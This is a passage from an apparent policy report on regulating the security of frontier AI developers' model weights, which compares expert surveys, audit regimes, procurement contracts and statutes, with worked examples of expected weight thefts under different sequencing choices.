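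The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and their doubts about feasibility grew as the rounds went on. The most promising categories, in their view, were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. The least promising were mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought Congress and federal agencies were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest concentrating on measures that do not need the federal government, including legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

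This seems to reverse the ratings of Mitch and colleagues, but the two studies covered different questions. The ratings mostly cover what a regime would achieve once it existed. The Delphi panel also considered whether anyone could or should create it, and a measure can be effective in principle but have almost no chance of passing.

An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce risk, and they considered a broad range of them effective and technically feasible. Depending on the type of risk, between 62 and 87 per cent agreed that third-party audits before a model's release would be effective. Experts can therefore rate audits highly for effectiveness but poorly once they also consider politics. Politics does not explain the whole disagreement, because the Delphi panel was also unsure whether most measures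 were desirable.

The panel was also considering catastrophic harm from AI in general, and the measures it favoured suit some dangers better than others. An outside researcher with an ordinary account can find and report a way round a model's guardrails, but cannot inspect the private network where the developer keeps the model's weights. Rewards for disclosure could encourage employees to report weak security, but would do little to reveal a theft that nobody at the company had noticed.

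The panel's 24 members are too few to represent expert opinion as a whole, and they answered before California passed SB 53, before AI agents attacked outside companies and before Congress had a detailed bipartisan bill. Their political forecast has held up fairly well so far. By early December 2026, states had passed laws and companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, but Congress had not passed a general statute. Their doubts about strict rules are harder to test, because no American developer has yet had to meet a compulsory security level.

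### Combining regimes

Governments can combine these options. The electricity standards, for example, pair industry drafting with federal enforcement. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI auditors. A nonprofit body would hold auditors to account and could revoke their accreditation, while the government would have the final say on the body's standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit companies listed on American stock markets. This arrangement would give auditors a reason to be strict even though developers choose and pay them.

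They would also add audit requirements to government purchasing, with especially strong ones for AI in health care and defence. In the five-developer example, adding contracts to a working statute makes little difference. If the contracts cut the risk at three developers from 10 per cent to 8, the chance of at least one theft falls from 41 per cent to 37. Adding them to the statute that firms meet only on paper helps far more. The risk at those three developers drops from 20 per cent to 8, and the overall chance falls from 67 per cent to 50. Contracts therefore help most when the regulator is weak, provided that someone other than that regulator checks compliance with them.

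Combining regimes can multiply the burden. A developer might face one audit for Illinois, another for the Pentagon and a third for its insurer. The authorities could avoid much of this duplication by accepting a single thorough assessment, as federal agencies do when they reuse FedRAMP evidence. They would first have to agree on its scope, which would need to include the developer's research network.

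### Contracts first, a statute later

A government that cannot pass a statute quickly could start with contract terms and legislate later. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, compared five proposals for governing AI but did not compare their timing, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of steps. Their approach is still useful for deciding what to do first. They look for assumptions that several proposals share, because policymakers can invest in those without committing to one plan. Most of the five proposals depended on skilled people and on workable processes for managing AI risks.

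SAFE-AI, SecureAI and FASSO would all require trained assessors and reliable ways to test a developer's defences, so paying for these now makes sense whichever regime comes later. Procurement contracts could give assessors practice at a few developers before a statute covered the rest, and could show which requirements are unworkable before Congress makes them compulsory.

The five-developer example can illustrate the value of starting early. With no regime, the expected number of thefts is two a year, which is five developers multiplied by 40 per cent. Contracts reduce it to about one a year and a working statute to one every two years. Suppose a statute would take two years to set up. Over ten years, the possible courses compare as follows:

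| Course of action | Expected thefts in ten years |
|---|---|
| No regime for two years, then a statute | 8 |
| Contracts for two years, then a statute | About 6 |
| Contracts for all ten years | About 10 |

In this example, starting with contracts prevents about two thefts if the statute still arrives on time. But if legislators decide that contracts have solved the problem and never pass the statute, the result is worse than waiting would have been. Contracts are the better first step unless they delay the statute by more than about three and a half years.

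Delays of that length have happened before. The electricity industry relied on voluntary standards for 37 years, and the Pentagon accepted its suppliers' own assurances for years. Opponents of stronger rules can point to an existing scheme, and firms that have paid to comply with it have a reason to resist a new one. A first step can also disappear, as the White House's 2022 policy on software security did in 2026.

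A weak federal statute could be harder to compensate for than a weak contract clause, because it might override stronger state laws. Legislators who want a modest statute as a first step could leave stronger state rules in force until federal inspectors are ready to enforce federal rules that are at least as strict.

Setting a deadline for the next step helps, but officials can cancel it, as the Pentagon did with its deadline for outside audits. Congress could instead write a default into statute. For example, if the regulator had not issued its own standards within 18 months, developers above the threshold would have to adopt the SL3 measures on RAND's 2024 list. Parts of that list would be out of date by then, and some measures might suit certain developers badly. But the regulator could replace the list at any time by publishing better standards, and neither officials nor developers could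 avoid the requirement by delaying that work.
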